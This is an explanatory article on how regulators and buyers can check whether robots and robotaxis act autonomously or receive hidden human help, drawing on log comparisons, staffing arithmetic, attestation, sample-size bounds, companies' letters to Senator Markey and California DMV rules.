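An inspector with access to the records can check where each movement came from. Suppose a VLA on a server generates a robot's movements, and the robot executes two action chunks a second, or 7,200 an hour. The inspector compares the robot's log with the server's record of each model run and with the records from the operators' consoles.

| Action chunks in one hour | Number | Working time |
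|---|---|---|
| Match a model run on the server | 7,020 | 58.5 minutes |
| Match commands from an operator's console | 168 | 84 seconds |
| Match neither | 12 | 6 seconds |

In this invented example, a person controlled the robot for at least 84 seconds. The maker should have to explain the other 12 chunks, which might come from a fallback program on the robot, a lost record or an undisclosed console.

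A maker could defeat a simple count by leaving the model running while a person steers, so that every chunk seems to have a matching model run. The inspector should therefore also compare the movement the model proposed with the one the robot made. Human advice is harder to find, because if someone types "take the left cup" and the VLA produces the movement, every chunk matches a model run even though a person made the decision. So the inspector also has to trace each instruction and each step of the plan to its source.

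The logs may also be false. Regularly giving an outsider fingerprints of the logs makes it possible to detect later changes, but not a console session the maker never recorded. The inspector can look for missing sessions by independently measuring the robot's network traffic and asking about any unexplained connection.

Autonomous vehicle companies already keep many of the records this test needs, according to their letters to Senator Markey. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, wrote that it starts recording when a remote assistant opens the software and links the session to that person's user ID. May Mobility enters its assistants' proposals in the vehicle's log and records their screens. Tesla logs all remote actions. A regulator could request these records for 100 randomly chosen trips, and the company wouldn't have to build a new system to provide them.

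### Counting the people on duty

Staffing sets an upper limit on how much help a fleet can get:

most help per robot = staff on duty ÷ robots at work

Waymo's February figures were 70 agents for 3,000 cars. If every car was on the road and every agent was always busy, each car would get an average of 84 seconds of attention an hour. With 70 agents on duty around the clock, Waymo has 11,760 hours of agent time a week, or at most 1.8 minutes for each of the week's 400,000 rides.

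If the staffing figure is correct, Waymo's staff therefore can't be driving most of the rides. But 1.8 minutes per ride would be enough for several of the interactions described in Waymo's letter, which typically last seconds. The actual time spent on them must be lower, because agents also wait for requests, deal with police and arrange towing.

An inspector would check the staffing figure against shift schedules, login records and contractors' invoices. The invoices matter because a maker can truthfully report few remote employees while another company supplies the rest of the remote staff. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, where vendor companies help oversee them.

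Having many operators doesn't prove hidden help either, because they may only be producing training data. The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, a "robot puppeteer" who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee to train humanoids. A robot maker may need dozens of people like Flores even if none of them ever controls a customer's robot. Login records can show whether operators are producing training data or controlling customers' robots.

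An inspector can also run an inexpensive surprise test outside the staff's shifts. At May Mobility, most assistants work from 9:45 a.m. to 6 p.m., and some start at 7:45. If a robot maker had similar hours and its robots worked just as well at 3 a.m., that would be good evidence that the staff weren't steering them. A second team in another time zone could defeat this test, so the inspector should compare the results with network traffic from the same night.

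### What remote attestation can add

Remote attestation takes three steps.

1. The checker sends the robot a random number.
2. A security chip in the robot combines that number with fingerprints of the software, recorded as the robot started up, and signs the result.
3. The checker verifies the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the approved version.

The random number prevents the robot from sending an old answer again.

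Even if the fingerprints match, someone may still have sent the robot commands. The approved software may contain a remote-control function, as NEO's does, and the fingerprints are the same whether or not anyone uses it. A robot with a cloud planner could also load the approved software and then get its plans from a person at the other end of the connection.

Attestation is more useful when combined with an inspection of the software. Suppose a laboratory examines one version and finds that the robot accepts movement commands only from its onboard model, or that it records every remote command in a log that staff can't switch off. Attestation can then show that robots in customers' homes loaded that version. If the model runs in the cloud, the server would need attestation too, and the robot would have to refuse plans from any other source.

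### How many tasks a tester has to watch

Suppose a tester watches a robot complete a number of tasks, n, and nobody helps it. The robot might still need help occasionally. If the chance of needing help is p for each task, the chance of seeing no help at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 is a rounded value of −ln 0.05, or 2.996.

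| Tasks watched, all without help | Upper bound on the rate of help |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

A maker that claims its robot needs help in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks therefore has to show about 3,000 tasks without any help. If the tester sees the robot get help once, the bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, and the same claim needs about 4,700 tasks. A robot that needs help in a quarter of its tasks could still complete a ten-task demonstration without any.

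The time needed to reach 3,000 tasks depends on the job. A warehouse with 64 robots that each pack one item a minute would take 47 minutes, while a home robot that does ten chores a day would take 300 days.

But the formula assumes that the tasks are independent, and those 47 minutes in one warehouse are not. If the robots all handle the same few products under the same lights, the test says little about next week's products. Homes have a similar problem, because a robot that struggles with one family's drawers will struggle with them every time. A standard correction is:

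effective number of tasks = total tasks ÷ (1 + (tasks per home − 1) × correlation)

The correlation measures how similar the results within one home are, from 0 to 1. With a correlation of 0.05, 100 tasks in each of 30 homes count as only about 500 independent tasks, so the bound is 1 in 170 instead of 1 in 1,000. Ten tasks in each of 300 homes count as about 2,070, which gives a bound of 1 in 690. A tester with a fixed budget should visit more homes and spend less time in each.

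Updates can also invalidate the count. If the maker replaces the model after 1,500 tasks, those tasks are evidence only about the earlier version. The claim has to include the software version, and the provider of a cloud model has to keep that version in place throughout the test.

A test can also mislead if operators know about it and hold back their help, or if the maker picks easy rooms. Drawing 3,000 tasks at random from several months of ordinary records avoids both problems, if the inspector can trust the records. It would also cost far less than watching 3,000 chores.

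### What robotaxi companies have disclosed

Robotaxi companies have published more about their remote staff than humanoid makers have. Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its remote assistance programme. The auditors reviewed training and daily practice, and spent several days watching the staff at work. According to Waymo's letter, they also examined whether the work was remote assistance or remote driving. TÜV SÜD concluded that Waymo's policies and practices followed the best practice of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group.

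The audit is stronger evidence than Waymo's word alone, because outsiders watched the agents work. But the industry itself wrote the best practice used in the audit, with Aurora leading the effort to define remote assistance. Waymo's announcement also gives no figure for how often its cars get help. And following the best practice didn't ensure that Waymo had enough capacity for an emergency. A month after the announcement, requests overwhelmed its staff during the San Francisco blackout.

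The table summarises what seven companies told Senator Markey in February and March 2026. Latency is the one-way delay between the vehicle and the remote staff.

| Company | What remote staff can do | Where they work | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information and advice | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | Michigan | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
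| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest a path | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Give advice, move the car slightly, or drive it at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Give advice, including paths | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Give guidance, including paths | United States | 333 ms at worst |

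Six of the seven companies told Markey that their staff don't drive the vehicles remotely. But Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles an hour, with the steering at a fixed angle, to get it off a fast road. Waymo says it has never used the tool outside training. Tesla says direct control is a last resort, and that its staff can begin it only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped.

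Latency is a poor substitute for the missing figures on how often people help, because a company with low latency could still have cars that need help often. Latency matters greatly when a person is steering remotely, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Nobody has established what delay is dangerous when a person is advising a stationary car.

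### California's rules on remote staff and advertising

California requires companies to disclose some of this to the DMV, which adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a company that wants to deploy driverless cars to certify that each car has a communication link for remote support, with a redundant network, and that the company monitors the link continuously. The company must also describe what happens if the link fails.

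The company has to send the DMV photographs of the equipment its remote staff use, such as screens, joysticks and steering wheels. A steering wheel on a desk suggests that someone could drive a car remotely, and the DMV can ask why it is there. But a photograph doesn't show how often anyone uses the equipment, and the lack of a steering wheel doesn't rule out remote driving, because a person can also steer with a keyboard.

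California's DMV no longer requires companies testing autonomous cars to report every disengagement, meaning every time someone or something switches off the autonomous mode. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that these reports included routine and precautionary interventions and gave little insight into safety. Test drivers' interventions now count only when they respond to a failure that prevents the system from driving reliably.

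That change is reasonable for measuring safety, and it removes a reason for test drivers to hesitate before taking over. But it makes autonomy harder to measure because it leaves out routine help, which buyers want to know about. Companies must also report immobilised driverless cars every quarter, but those reports probably won't include cases where a remote assistant answers a question before the car gets stuck.

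California also restricts what manufacturers may claim. A manufacturer advertising a vehicle for sale or lease may call it autonomous only if the vehicle meets the state's definition and the manufacturer held the necessary permit when it built the vehicle. The California DMV also treats a name or other term as a claim of autonomy if it would probably lead a reasonably prudent person to believe that the vehicle is autonomous.

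In a January 2026 draft, the California DMV (2026) left driver-assistance systems out of its definition of autonomous vehicles if they can't keep driving without a person's constant control or active monitoring. To decide whether a vehicle qualifies, the department may consider the maker's own demonstrations and media reports, so a promotional video can count as evidence. Rules on marketing had already put Tesla's California sales at risk because of how it promoted Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, though Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the company had avoided a halt to sales.

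None of this applies to humanoids or warehouse robots. General laws against misleading advertising do apply, but they don't define "autonomous", so a regulator would have to show in each case what buyers understood the word to mean. A rule like California's could work for home robots if it covered specific tasks, so that a maker could advertise that its robot opens the door autonomously but couldn't call it an autonomous housekeeper.

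### Confidentiality and the case for disclosure

The seven companies gave different reasons for not disclosing how often their remote staff help. Waymo argues that competitors could use the figure to learn about its engineering progress and growth plans. It also says that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent answers, so the raw number of requests would make them seem more reliant on help than they are. Nuro warns that details could create security weaknesses or reveal private information. May Mobility says that the rate changes constantly and that companies count differently, so the numbers could be misleading.

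The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey replies that companies make bold claims about autonomy and safety, and that lawmakers and the public can't judge those claims without knowing how much the cars depend on people. It also points to the car that passed a school bus after incorrect remote advice. If remote advice can cause a violation, how often cars receive it matters for safety, not only for marketing.

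Companies have good security reasons to withhold network diagrams and emergency procedures, but publishing how often their cars receive help per 1,000 miles would be of very little use to an intruder. The concern that such numbers could mislead is a reason to define them better. Companies could report three counts separately: requests from the car, answers that arrived before the car had resolved the question itself, and answers that changed what the car did. The questions that Waymo's cars quickly resolve on their own would then appear only in the first count.

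Percentages without totals don't show how often people help a robot. Motional told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and only about 6% now. The drop may reflect real progress, but people could still be helping as often as before, or more. If total interactions had grown from 100 to 2,000, those involving such obstacles would have risen from 90 to 120.

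The most serious objection to disclosure is commercial secrecy, because how often a company's robots need human help reveals how far its technology has progressed and what its service costs. A regulator could reduce the harm by collecting exact figures in confidence and publishing them in broad ranges or after a delay. Several companies have not ruled this out. Aurora offered the senator's office a briefing that would protect its information, and Tesla said it would discuss alternatives through appropriate channels.

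Senator Edward J. Markey's office has announced a bill that would set standards for remote staff's location, qualifications and latency, and would require companies to report on their operations. A warehouse that buys 64 robots can write the three counts into the contract without waiting for a law, along with the right to compare them with the robots' own logs.
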